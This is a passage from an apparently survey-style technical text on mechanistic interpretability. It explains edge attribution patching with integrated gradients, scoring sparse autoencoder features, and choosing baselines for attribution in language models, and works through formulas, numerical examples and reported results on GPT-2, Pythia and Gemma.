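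### Averaging gradients over blended prompts

EAP has the same form as an older way of scoring input tokens, which multiplies the change in a token's embedding by a gradient. Since Sundararajan and colleagues had designed IG to fix the weaknesses of methods like that one, Hanna and colleagues applied the same fix to edges. There is no word halfway between "key" and "keys", but there is a vector halfway between their embeddings, and the model can run on it. If $e$ and $e'$ are the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, the score is

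$$\mathrm{EAP\text{-}IG}(u,v)=(z'_u-z_u)^\top\,\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_v L\!\left(e'+\tfrac{k}{m}(e-e')\right).$$

With $m=1$, the only blend is the clean prompt itself and the formula reduces to EAP. The full procedure, from prompts to a tested circuit, is as follows:

1. Collect pairs of clean and corrupted prompts with the same number of tokens, and choose a loss.
2. Run the model on both prompts of a pair, store the output of every node, and compute the differences $z'_u-z_u$.
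3. For each $k$ from 1 to $m$, blend the two sets of embeddings, run the model on the blend, and backpropagate the loss to get the gradient at every node's input. Hanna and colleagues use $m=5$.
4. Average the $m$ gradients at each node.
5. For every edge, take the dot product of the sender's difference and the receiver's average gradient. Add up the results over token positions and average them over the prompt pairs.
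6. Start a circuit that contains only the logits. Among all edges that lead into a node already in the circuit, add the one with the highest absolute score, along with its sender. Repeat until the circuit has $n$ edges.
7. Delete any node that has no incoming or no outgoing edges in the circuit, together with its remaining edges. Repeat until there are no such nodes.
8. Run the model on the clean prompts, with every edge outside the circuit carrying its corrupted value, and measure the task metric.

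The last step gives the circuit's faithfulness. Hanna and colleagues rescale the metric so that tasks are comparable:

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{M_{\text{circuit}}-M_{\text{corrupted}}}{M_{\text{clean}}-M_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

A value of 1 means the circuit performs as well as the whole model on clean prompts, and 0 means it does no better than the whole model on corrupted ones.

### Choosing the edges

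Syed and colleagues kept the edges with the highest absolute scores, but a high-scoring edge may lead into a node with no outgoing edges in the circuit. The greedy search in step 6 prevents this by working backwards from the logits. It can still leave nodes with no incoming edges, which are useless because all their input is corrupted, so the pruning in step 7 remains necessary. The search may also miss a node whose outgoing edges all have low scores, even if its incoming edges have high scores.

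Finding the best connected circuit is a hard optimisation problem, but it is feasible for small models. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) replaced the greedy search with integer linear programming, which searches for the set of edges with the highest total score under constraints on size and connection. In early experiments, this found circuits with much higher total scores, but they were hardly more faithful. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, the area between the circuits' faithfulness curve and the ideal value of 1 (smaller is better) fell from 0.041 to 0.037. In the larger model Gemma-2 2B, it rose from 0.056 to 0.065. Nikankin and colleagues suspect that the limiting factor is now the accuracy of the scores, which a better search can't improve.

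Absolute scores are used because some components lower the model's performance on a task, and a circuit that omits them can outperform one that includes them while describing the model less accurately. The sign of an edge's score can change between samples of the data, so its stability needs checking before the sign is interpreted. When Nikankin and colleagues computed EAP-IG scores on ten samples of the indirect object data, 9.1% of GPT-2 Small's edges (leaving out those with scores close to zero) were positive in some samples and negative in others.

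### What the blends make visible

EAP-IG blends the inputs at the start of the network, so every later layer recomputes its attention weights on each blend. The average gradient can therefore include the steep part of a saturated softmax.

Suppose the two-key head's score gap rises linearly from 0 on the corrupted prompt to 8 on the clean one. At five blends of the prompts, the gap is 1.6, 3.2, 4.8, 6.4 and 8, and the sigmoid's gradient is 0.1398, 0.0376, 0.0081, 0.0017 and 0.0003. Multiplying the average gradient by 8 gives an estimate of 0.300 for the change in attention weight. The true change is 0.4997, and EAP's single gradient gives 0.0027. The EAP-IG estimate is still 40% too low, but it is no longer close to zero. Almost all of the improvement comes from the two blends nearest the corrupted prompt.

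Blending also allows the loss to be the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which EAP cannot use. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, here how far the patched model's predictions are from the unpatched model's. It suits any task because it doesn't require specifying right and wrong answers. But the divergence is never negative and is zero when nothing has been patched, so the clean run is at a minimum. The gradient there is zero, and EAP would give every edge a score of zero. For this reason, Syed and colleagues used only task-specific metrics.

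On every blend except the last, the predictions differ from the clean ones and the divergence has a nonzero gradient. As a simplified example, suppose the loss is $x^2$, with $x=0$ on the clean prompt and $x=1$ on the corrupted one. The gradient is $2x$, which is 0 at the clean prompt, so EAP gives 0. With five blends, $x$ is 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, and the average gradient is 0.8. EAP-IG therefore gives 0.8, while the true change is 1. The last blend, at $k=m$, is the clean prompt, so its gradient is 0.

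### Why the score is not a path integral

EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient at the receiver by the total difference in the sender's output, as though that output had changed at a constant rate. The result is not an integrated gradient for the edge, because the activations inside the model generally don't move in a straight line, even though the embeddings do as they go from corrupted to clean. For example, a head's output may hardly change over the first three blends and then jump as its attention switches to another token.

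The correct formula for an internal activation was already known. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, asked how much of the attribution that IG assigns to the inputs flows through a given neuron $y$, and called this quantity conductance. By the chain rule it is

$$\mathrm{Cond}^y(x)=\sum_i(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

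Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that the sum over inputs collapses, because $\sum_i (x_i-x'_i)\,\partial y/\partial x_i$ is just the rate at which $y$ changes along the path:

$$\mathrm{Cond}^y(x)=\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{dy}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha .$$

*Robust Attribution Regularization* (Chen, Wu et al., 2019) describes the same result geometrically. The earlier layers map the straight line between the inputs to a curve in the hidden layer's activation space, and conductance integrates along that curve. Completeness still holds because the total of a path integral depends only on its endpoints, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out. The conductances of all the neurons in a layer therefore add up to the change in output.

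Lundstrom and colleagues note that the idea extends to sequences of neurons in several layers, and an edge is a short sequence of this kind. If $z_u(\alpha)$ is the sender's output on the blend at $\alpha$, the chain-rule score of an edge is

$$C(u,v)=-\int_0^1\nabla_v L(\alpha)^\top\,\frac{dz_u}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha .$$

The minus sign is there because EAP-IG measures the change from clean to corrupted. If the sender's output changes linearly with $\alpha$, $dz_u/d\alpha$ equals $z_u-z'_u$ throughout and can be moved outside the integral, which leaves the EAP-IG score with infinitely many steps. Otherwise the chain-rule integral and the EAP-IG score can differ. For example, if the sender's output is $\alpha^2$ and the loss is the square of that output, then, ignoring signs, the chain rule gives $\int_0^1 2\alpha^2\cdot 2\alpha\,d\alpha=1$, which is the true change. As the number of steps grows,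 EAP-IG instead converges to $1\times\int_0^1 2\alpha^2\,d\alpha=2/3$.

The chain-rule scores of the 157 edges into GPT-2 Small's logits would add up exactly to the change in loss, because everything that affects the output passes through one of those edges. The EAP-IG scores of the same edges need not add up to that change, so completeness is not a reliable check on them. Adding up the scores of all 32,491 edges is not a meaningful check with either formula, because a signal from an early layer crosses many edges on its way to the output and the total counts it at each one.

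The chain-rule score takes little more computation. Shrikumar and colleagues approximate the integral by multiplying the gradient at each step by the change in activation since the previous step, then summing the products. EAP-IG already runs the model on each blend, so an implementation would only have to keep the senders' outputs from one blend to the next.

It is less clear that the exact integral would find better circuits. EAP-IG is meant to approximate patching, which replaces the clean activation with the corrupted one, so the values in between don't matter. Suppose that a sender outputs $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, and that the loss is this output multiplied by another activation equal to $\alpha$. Patching the sender has no effect, because its clean and corrupted values are both 0, and EAP-IG gives it a score of zero. The exact integral gives it a score of magnitude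 1/6, which the other activation's score cancels. These scores satisfy completeness, but the sender's score is a worse estimate of the effect of patching it.

Experiments on image networks without attention also suggest that exact path integrals are not always the best predictors of the effect of ablation. Dhamdhere and colleagues removed filters one at a time and found that the resulting drop in score had a correlation of 0.79 with conductance and 0.92 with the activation times a single gradient, although they warn that removing filters singly favours the second method. Shrikumar and colleagues removed a tenth of the neurons in each of two layers of a digit classifier and found almost identical errors for conductance and for a single gradient times the difference in activation. They rightly advise against generalising from this result, because they measured the output before the final softmax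 to avoid saturation.

Multiplying by the sender's difference protects EAP-IG from a worse error, which is giving an effect the wrong sign. An older measure, internal influence, can make this error because it uses the average gradient alone. If a neuron's value falls from 0 to −1 and the output equals that value, the neuron's internal influence is +1 even though it lowered the output. Internal influence had a correlation of only 0.49 with the ablation results of Dhamdhere and colleagues.

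### Results on six tasks

Hanna and colleagues tested EAP-IG on GPT-2 Small with the six tasks below, building circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges and going up to 2,000 if none of these was faithful. They wanted circuits with 1–2% of the edges and a faithfulness of at least 0.85. For comparison, they also built circuits from real activation patching scores, which have no approximation error.

| Task | Clean prompt and answer | Change in the corrupted prompt | Faithfulness of EAP and EAP-IG circuits |
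|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | "… John gave a bottle of milk to" (Mary) | A third name replaces the second "John" | Both level off near 0.6 |
| Gender bias | "The nurse said that" (she) | "man" replaces "nurse" | Both exceed 0.8 |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" (42 or later) | The first year ends in 01 | EAP-IG about 0.1 higher in small circuits |
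| Capital and country | "Tirana, the capital of" (Albania) | Another capital | EAP-IG at least 0.2 higher at every size |
| Subject–verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" (are) | "key" replaces "keys" | EAP fails completely below 1,000 edges |
| Hypernymy | "diamonds, and other" (gems) | A member of another category | A large gap that grows with size |

The gains are largest for subject–verb agreement and hypernymy (naming the category that a thing belongs to). On subject–verb agreement, EAP scored the edge from the embeddings to the first layer's feedforward block too low. Without that edge, many heads in the circuit had no input, so pruning removed them, and at 100 and 200 edges it removed the entire circuit. EAP-IG and activation patching both scored this edge highly. The size of the gain therefore reflects how much a circuit can depend on a single edge, and is not evidence that EAP-IG's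 scores were much more accurate overall.

On hypernymy, EAP-IG with KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit within 2,000 edges, while EAP's circuit at that size was only halfway to full faithfulness. The EAP-IG circuit even outperformed those built from real patching scores. Hanna and colleagues are wary of this result because the circuit may perform well partly by leaving out heads that hurt performance on the task.

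On indirect object identification, integration brought almost no benefit. The whole model prefers the right name by 3.80 logits, and a faithfulness of 0.6 corresponds to a preference of about 2.3. Circuits found with activation patching quickly passed 0.8, so more faithful circuits exist than the ones selected using the integrated scores. The shortfall appeared when the metric was logit difference, but not when it was KL divergence. A practitioner whose circuit levels off well below 1 could therefore try the other metric before concluding that the behaviour is spread too widely to isolate.

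The same pattern held in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and Pythia-2.8B. Wherever the two methods differed noticeably, EAP-IG found the more faithful circuits, and hypernymy was again especially hard. The complete failure on subject–verb agreement did not recur, though Hanna and colleagues did not test very small circuits. They used only 100 examples per task and did not compare against activation patching circuits, because patching every edge in models this large would have taken too much compute.

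These experiments show that averaging gradients helps to find faithful circuits, but not how much of the help comes from saturated attention. Gradients also pass through feedforward blocks, which have flat regions of their own, and three of the tasks use differences in probability, which adds another softmax at the output.

### Better circuits from scores that are barely more accurate

The obvious explanation for the gains is that EAP-IG estimates the effect of patching more accurately. Hanna and colleagues checked this against their activation patching scores for GPT-2 Small, and the results point in different directions:

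- The Pearson correlation between EAP-IG's scores and the patching scores was above 0.8 on every task, and EAP's was always lower.
- The average error of EAP-IG was usually smaller than that of EAP, but the difference was tiny compared with the errors themselves.
- EAP ranked the full set of edges better, as measured by the Kendall correlation, which checks for every pair of edges whether two rankings put them in the same order.
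- EAP-IG's top edges overlapped more with those from patching, but in general only among the top 50 or so.

These findings are compatible because the measures weight edges differently. A few very large scores can dominate a Pearson correlation, whereas a Kendall correlation depends mostly on the tens of thousands of edges that hardly matter. Hanna and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG gets the performance-critical edges right, which is what matters for finding a circuit. The missing edge in subject–verb agreement supports this. A direct test would be to replace EAP's scores with EAP-IG's for the top 50 edges only and see whether the resulting circuits are as faithful as EAP-IG's.

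A plausible reason EAP ranks the minor edges better is that patching a weak edge barely moves the model from its clean state, where EAP takes its gradient. EAP-IG takes most of its gradients on blends in which every other component is partly corrupted too. This adds error for an edge that the clean gradient would have scored well, but the error is worth accepting for an edge behind a saturated softmax.

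Activation patching corrupts one edge and leaves the rest clean, while a faithfulness test corrupts all but 1–2% of the edges. EAP-IG's gradients from partly corrupted states may therefore be a better guide to which edges matter in that test. This could explain how EAP-IG beat real patching scores on hypernymy, but the explanation needs an experiment to test it.

A circuit can contain most of the manually identified components and still be unfaithful. Hanna and colleagues took the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the nodes in a published circuit for indirect object identification, and its faithfulness was zero. The equivalent circuit for the greater-than task reached 51%. Earlier work had treated overlap with manually identified circuits as evidence that EAP succeeds.

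A faithful circuit may also contain little that is specific to its task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested five models with up to 4 billion parameters, using a version of EAP-IG that scores nodes instead of edges. Removing the circuit for one task lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing the circuits for other tasks did. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were feedforward blocks. The block that was essential for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 Small may be a similar case, since it reads the embeddings before almost anything else does. A high EAP-IG score can mean that an edge carries information about grammatical number, or only that the model cannot process any sentence without that edge.

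Component rankings also depend on the scoring method. When Li and Subramani scored the same components with relevance patching, which changes the rules for passing gradients backwards instead of integrating, the rank correlation with EAP-IG was only 0.36. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped less than EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) scores heads and feedforward weights by finding directions that the gradients share across paraphrases of a prompt, without blends or corrupted prompts. It reports results comparable to or better than those of EAP and its variants on twelve tasks in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M. Its units are much coarser than edges, so it can't replace EAP-IG for identifying which component supplied a head's query. But its results suggest that researchers who only need to rank whole components may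 not need an integration path.

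## Scoring sparse features with integrated gradients

EAP-IG can show that a feedforward block matters without showing what the block contributes, because a single block or attention head usually does many things at once. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) scored much smaller units that are easier to interpret, such as a feature that is active on plural nouns. Their integration path interpolates activations inside the model, at one place at a time, whereas EAP-IG's path blends the embeddings of two prompts.

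### Features and errors as parts of the model

The features come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to reconstruct an activation $\mathbf x$ from a few directions in a large dictionary:

$$\mathbf x=\sum_i f_i\,\mathbf v_i+\mathbf b+\boldsymbol\epsilon .$$

Each $\mathbf v_i$ is a unit vector, and $f_i \ge 0$ measures how strongly feature $i$ is active. The vector $\mathbf b$ is a constant, and $\boldsymbol\epsilon$ is the error, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Marks and colleagues trained SAEs for Pythia-70M, a six-layer language model. The SAEs cover the embeddings and each layer's attention output, feedforward output and residual stream (the running sum of the embeddings and all outputs so far). Each SAE has 64 times as many features as the activation has coordinates, but on average only 3 to 215 are active on a token, depending on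 the SAE's location in the model.

These SAEs leave between 1% and 17% of the variance unexplained. Discarding this error would change the model's behaviour, so the method keeps it as a separate node beside the features. The right-hand side then equals the original activation exactly, and the model's output stays the same. The computation now runs through the features and the error node, which a researcher can score. The error node's score shows how much of the effect the features miss.

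This set-up can produce zero gradients even without saturation. The obvious way to compute the error is to subtract the SAE's reconstruction from $\mathbf x$. If the software differentiates through that subtraction, the error cancels any change a feature makes to the reconstruction, and every feature gets a gradient of exactly zero. Marks and colleagues avoid this by treating the error as a constant when they differentiate with respect to the features. They also pass the gradient with respect to $\mathbf x$ directly to the earlier layers, which would otherwise receive the wrong gradient. If all features score zero, this bug is the first thing to rule out, before softmax saturation.

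### The indirect effect and its two estimates

Marks and colleagues measure the importance of a node $a$ by its indirect effect, $\mathrm{IE}(a)$, which is the change in the metric $L$ when activation patching sets $a$ to its value on the corrupted prompt. In one of their examples, the clean prompt is "The teacher", the corrupted prompt is "The teachers", and the metric is the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". A feature has a large indirect effect if patching in its value from "The teachers" pushes the model towards "are". For data without matched prompts, they set the node to zero instead.

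The cheaper estimate is attribution patching, with its single gradient on the clean run. The integrated estimate averages the gradient over $N=10$ points:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\text{ig}}(a)=(a_{\text{corr}}-a_{\text{clean}})\cdot\frac1N\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\nabla_a L\,\Big|_{\,a_{\text{corr}}+\frac kN(a_{\text{clean}}-a_{\text{corr}})} .$$

To compute it for one place in the model, such as the residual stream after layer 2:

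1. Run the model on both prompts, store the activations at that place, and use the SAE to split them into features and errors.
2. Run the clean prompt again, but replace the activations there with their corrupted values. Let all later layers recompute, and backpropagate the metric to get a gradient for every feature and for the error.
3. Repeat this with activations 10% of the way from corrupted to clean, then 20%, and so on up to 90%.
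4. Average the ten gradients and multiply each node's average by its difference between the two prompts.

The input tokens and everything earlier in the model stay fixed during these runs. After scoring every place this way, Marks and colleagues average the scores over many prompt pairs and keep the nodes whose absolute score exceeds a threshold. The 2024 version of their formula omits the factor $1/N$, so implementing it literally would make all scores ten times too large for a given threshold. The final version (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) includes the factor.

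For the two-key head whose gap goes from 0 to 8, this formula gives 0.600 for a node that sets the gap, compared with a true effect of 0.4997. The estimate is too high because the ten points include the corrupted end of the path, where the sigmoid is steepest, but not the clean end.

Features at the same location in the model do not depend on one another, so all of them can move in the same ten runs. By completeness, their scores and the error's score add up approximately to the effect of patching the whole activation. In the residual stream, patching every token position reproduces the corrupted run from that layer onwards, so the scores should add up to roughly the difference in the metric between the two prompts. EAP-IG's scores do not have this completeness property. On any joint path, however, each score is only a share of the total effect.

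Moving all the features and the error together also means that $\mathbf x$ travels in a straight line whatever the dictionary. If $\bar{\mathbf g}$ is the average gradient with respect to $\mathbf x$, the score of feature $i$ is

$$(f_{i,\text{corr}}-f_{i,\text{clean}})\;\mathbf v_i\cdot\bar{\mathbf g}.$$

The SAE therefore affects only how the total is divided, and a researcher who stores $\bar{\mathbf g}$ and the activations can try another SAE without running the model again.

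### One place at a time

Nodes that lie one after another in the computation cannot be interpolated in the same run. If an implementation interpolated the residual streams after layers 2 and 4 together, fixing the later one would overwrite everything that layers 3 and 4 had computed from the change in the earlier one. No change after layer 2 could then reach the output, so the gradient with respect to the earlier stream would be zero. If the later node is a feedforward output instead, the earlier node loses only the part of its effect that runs through that feedforward block.

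The rule depends on the architecture. In Pythia, the attention heads and the feedforward block of a layer take the same vector as input and do not affect each other, so one run can move both outputs. In most other transformers, the two need separate runs because the feedforward block takes the attention output as input. The number of runs grows with both $N$ and the depth of the model, so the method takes much more compute than EAP-IG. But the activation at the scored place moves in a straight line from its corrupted to its clean value, which makes the result a true integrated gradient, unlike an EAP-IG score.

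The choice of place also determines which attention weights can change along the path. If the path changes the residual stream that enters layer 3, the model recomputes the softmaxes in layer 3 and every later layer. If it changes the attention output of layer 3, the softmax in that layer has already run on the clean prompt, so the model recomputes only the softmaxes from layer 4 onwards.

Saturation in layer 3 is therefore visible in the scores of earlier features, such as those that supply a head's queries and keys. Scores for features in the attention output of layer 3, like the scores from self-attention attribution, cannot explain why a head attended where it did. A sparse feature circuit also cannot attribute the attention to a particular head, because the SAE reads the summed output of all the heads in a layer. The score of a residual-stream feature combines its effects through queries,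 keys and values. EAP-IG scores these effects separately, so it is better for tracing what influences a single head.

### Where integration changed the scores

Marks and colleagues found that a single gradient accurately estimates the indirect effect of most SAE features and errors, but underestimates effects in the feedforward block of layer 0 and in the early residual stream. Integration improved these estimates considerably, so Marks and colleagues used it in all their experiments. Their evidence is two scatter plots comparing estimated with exact effects on 30 sentences. They describe the improvement as significant but report no correlation or average error, so its size is hard to judge.

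The location of the errors is consistent with the low score that EAP gave the edge into GPT-2 Small's first feedforward block on the same task. Early nodes have the most computation between them and the output, including nearly all the softmaxes, so a gradient can vanish in more places. But the same paths pass through feedforward blocks and normalisation layers, which may also contribute to the errors. Comparing estimates with the attention weights frozen and unfrozen would show how much of the shortfall comes from attention.

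### The edges still rely on one gradient

Integration applies only to the nodes. For an edge from an earlier node $u$ to a later node $d$, Marks and colleagues multiply two gradients, both taken on the clean run:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}(u\to d)=\nabla_d L\,\big|_{\text{clean}}\;\nabla_u d\,\big|_{\text{clean}}\;(u_{\text{corr}}-u_{\text{clean}}).$$

Part of the effect between successive residual streams passes through the attention and feedforward nodes between them. Those nodes have their own edges, so the method subtracts that part from the edge between the streams, again using clean gradients.

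A saturated head can therefore be missing from the diagram even when its inputs and outputs are included. Suppose a residual-stream feature sets the gap in the two-key head, and the head's output is the metric. The feature's integrated score is 0.600, well above the node threshold of 0.1 that Marks and colleagues used for several of their circuits. Its edge to the head's output is scored with a single gradient, which gives 0.0027, below their edge threshold of 0.01. The circuit would show an important feature but not the connection through which it acts. A missing edge into an attention node is thus poor evidence that there is no connection. Patching the feature and measuring the change in the attention node is a simple way to check.

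### Results on subject–verb agreement

Marks and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of sentence in which the model must choose between a singular and a plural verb. The simplest is "The parents", and a harder one is "The athlete that the managers like", where the model has to ignore the nearer noun. They measured faithfulness on new sentences by setting every node outside the circuit to its average value. For comparison, they built circuits from neurons, the individual coordinates of the same activations. They later repeated the experiment on Gemma-2-2B, using public SAEs.

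| | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Feature and error nodes that explain most of the performance | About 100 | About 500 |
| Neurons that explain half of it | About 1,500 | About 50,000 |
| Nodes whose removal destroys the performance | A few | A few |
| Neurons whose removal does the same | Hundreds | Thousands |

The first two rows make the features look better than they are, because an error node is a whole vector and can carry far more information than a neuron. Marks and colleagues therefore repeated the test without error nodes. Removing the residual stream's error nodes was severely damaging and lowered the best faithfulness that a circuit of any size could reach. Removing only the error nodes of the attention and feedforward outputs was less harmful. So the features alone miss much of what the model uses for this task. The last two rows are better evidence for the features,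 since removing a few nodes destroyed performance even when all the error nodes remained.

A poor choice of neurons also made the advantage of sparse features look larger. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, note that the comparison used the output of the feedforward block, after its final matrix has mixed the neurons together. They applied integrated gradients to the values just before that matrix, on the same sentences in Llama 3.1 8B, and found circuits about 100 times smaller.

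These figures don't test integration well. Early nodes respond to particular words, and the test sentences contain different words from those used to find the circuit, so Marks and colleagues left the early layers out of the faithfulness measurement, starting at layer 2 in Pythia-70M. Single gradients had failed in those early layers, so circuits scored with a single gradient might have done nearly as well.

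The circuits are still informative. For subject-verb agreement across a relative clause, Pythia-70M has features that activate on singular or plural subjects, and others that mark where the clause begins and ends. Attention moves the subject's number to the end of the clause, where further features promote the matching verb form. This circuit shares over 85% of its features with the one for agreement across a prepositional phrase, as in "The secretaries near the cars". It has 86 nodes, few enough to label by hand, but its faithfulness is only 0.21.

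A practical test gives stronger evidence that the scores pick out features that matter. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could use gender to guess the profession. On data with both genders in both professions, it got the profession right 61.9% of the time, and its answers matched gender 87.4% of the time. Its circuit contained 67 features, and they judged 55 irrelevant to the profession. Switching those off raised accuracy on profession to 88.5% and cut the match with gender to 54.0%, close to chance. Switching off 55 random features changed almost nothing.

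### Larger models

Marks and colleagues kept using integrated gradients when they moved from a 70-million-parameter model to Gemma-2-2B. Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) instead used single gradients for the similarly sized Gemma-1 2B. In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, they studied how the model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, such as "hot → cold, big → small, fast →". They chose single gradients for efficiency, because one forward and one backward pass give the gradients for every layer, and the feature scores follow by the chain rule.

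Kharlapenko and colleagues found two groups of features. One is active on the answers in the examples and identifies the task, and the other is active on the arrow before an answer and makes the model carry out the task. Switching off features in the first group weakened those in the second. They held the attention weights fixed in that experiment, so it shows that attention carries the information forward, but not whether the first group also changes where the heads attend.

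The correlation between their estimated and actual effects stayed fairly low before layer 6, and outside the residual stream it was adequate only in the last third of the 18 layers. Partly for this reason, they searched for circuits only from layer 10 onwards, where 500 nodes gave an average faithfulness of about 0.6. They suggest that the poor estimates may be due to the quality of their SAEs, the harder tasks, or the way they added up effects over several tokens. The single gradient is another plausible cause, because it also failed in the early layers of Pythia-70M. Scoring a few early layers with integrated gradients would test this with less computation than integrating everywhere.

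Arora and colleagues started from integrated gradients but replaced it with relevance patching (RelP), because earlier work had found integrated gradients noisy in deep models and because accurate estimates need many backward passes. RelP takes one backward pass through a version of the model in which the attention weights and some other nonlinear factors are treated as constants. It found better circuits than ten-step integration in almost every comparison; the exception was SAE features in the residual stream, where it brought no improvement. With RelP, about 200 feedforward neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness.

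Arora and colleagues also compared edge scores, including an integrated version that would address the weakness in the original edge formula. RelP again performed best, reaching over 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 edges. They also computed the integrated edge scores with ten steps, so these comparisons do not establish how RelP would compare with a more accurate integral.

RelP holds the attention weights constant, so a neuron that acts only by changing where a head attends gets no credit through that head. RelP's success therefore doesn't show that it recovers effects hidden by saturated attention. The faithfulness test for feedforward neurons is also a weak check for this omission, because it ablates only neurons and leaves every attention head in place. RelP needs less compute and appears to work better for finding a small set of feedforward neurons in a large model, but a path that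 recomputes the softmax is still useful for finding the features that direct a head's attention, because it measures effects that RelP leaves out.

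## Choosing the baseline

The methods described so far start their paths from different baselines. Self-attention attribution starts from no attention, EAP-IG from the corrupted prompt, and the sparse-feature method from corrupted activations or zeros. Their scores therefore measure different things. In the two-key head, changing the baseline changed the size of the score, but it can also reverse the sign.

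Suppose a model's probability that a review is positive is $\sigma(x)$, where $x$ depends on a single adjective. The value of $x$ is 1 for "good", −2 for "terrible", 3 for "superb" and 0 for a blank. Only $x$ varies, so by completeness its attribution is the model's output at the input minus its output at the baseline.

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Attribution to "good" |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0.500 | +0.231 |
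| "terrible" | 0.119 | +0.612 |
| "superb" | 0.953 | −0.222 |

The word "good" raises the probability compared with a blank but lowers it compared with "superb". Both results are correct, so an attribution means little unless the researcher also gives the baseline.

### A matched prompt

With the corrupted prompt as the baseline, the scores show which parts of the model account for its different behaviour on the two prompts, which is usually what someone looking for a circuit wants to know. Both ends of the path are real text, and tokens that the prompts share keep their real embeddings throughout.

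The drawback is that a component with the same activation on both prompts gets a score of zero, because every score contains the change in activation as a factor. For example, an output might be $x_1x_2$, where $x_1$ is 1 if the sentence calls for a name and $x_2$ is 1 if the model has picked out the right one. The clean prompt has the values $(1,1)$. If the corrupted prompt has $(0,0)$, IG gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ half the credit each. If it has $(1,0)$, IG gives $x_2$ all the credit and $x_1$ none. A faithfulness test that fills in corrupted activations then won't reveal the omission of $x_1$, because its corrupted value equals its clean one.

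The prompts also need to line up token by token. If a name is one token and its replacement is two, every later word shifts by one position and the path blends unrelated words. Researchers therefore must pick replacements with the same number of tokens, which limits the behaviours they can study this way.

Ablation experiments show how much a matched prompt matters. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compared several ways of replacing the activations outside a circuit, and optimised a separate circuit for each. For indirect object identification, the loss was 0.191 with activations from a matched prompt and 1.779 with resampled activations, which come from unmatched inputs.

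On *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, circuits found with matched prompts also scored better than those found with mean activations or with constants optimised to do as little damage as possible. But the benchmark gives matched prompts an advantage because, as Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Matryoshka Attribution*, the test replaces activations outside the circuit with those from the matched prompt. The result is therefore good evidence for using the same reference to find a circuit as to test it, but weaker evidence that matched prompts are best for every purpose.

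### Zeros, padding and masks

Often the question is which words in a single text led to the prediction. The baseline should then be an input that carries no information. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the model's output at the baseline is close to zero, but they add that this isn't enough, because an image with a tiny adversarial change can also score zero for the right label. Attributions computed from that baseline would partly reflect the change. For text they used embeddings of all zeros, reasoning that training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings. They acknowledge that a zero embedding is not a valid input.

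Zero embeddings have a further drawback in many recent language models, which rescale each token's vector to a standard size before every attention layer. Halving all the embeddings then barely changes the input to the first attention layer. That layer's attention weights stay nearly constant until the path gets close to zero, so integration does little to correct for saturation there. A path between two real prompts avoids this because it also changes the direction of the vectors.

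The usual alternatives are the padding token, which fills short texts to a common length, and the mask token, which hides the words that models like BERT learn to guess. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, prefers the mask because training has taught the model to treat it as a stand-in for any word, whereas the untrained padding embedding could by chance lie close to a particular word. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, also prefer the mask, but suspect that padding does badly because training has changed its embedding. These explanations contradict each other, but the measurements favour the mask. At 100 tokens, Sinha Roy and Kundu got an output of 0.07 from a text of masks and 1.12 from one of padding. At one token, the outputs were 1.36 and 1.40, so neither was neutral. Because the output varies with length, it is worth checking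 at the length of the actual text.

A mask token is a suitable baseline only for a model trained to use one. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses it for a diffusion language model, which is trained to predict masked tokens at every position. The paper notes that autoregressive models, which predict each token from the earlier ones, have no trained equivalent, and that zero embeddings and padding are both unfamiliar to them. Sinha Roy and Kundu still suggest using either for GPT models. This is convenient, but the attributions may then partly reflect how the model reacts to an unfamiliar input.

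Some tokens should be the same in the baseline as in the input. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) compares mask, padding and mean baselines for RoBERTa, and leaves the classification, separator and padding tokens unchanged in all of them. Replacing these tokens would break the format that the model expects, and part of the change in output would come from that. However, unchanged tokens get a score of zero, so the scores can't show whether the model relies on a separator.

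### Means, zero activations and several baselines

For activations inside the model, a common baseline is the mean over a dataset. The scores then reflect how the input differs from a typical one. Anything constant across the dataset gets no credit, so the choice of dataset determines what the scores ignore. Using a separate mean for each position keeps more of the structure, but it makes sense only if the texts share a template, so that the fifth token, for example, plays the same role in all of them.

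*Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that a mean can lie close to the data and still be highly atypical. If a feature is 0 in half the texts and 10 in the other half, its mean of 5 never occurs.

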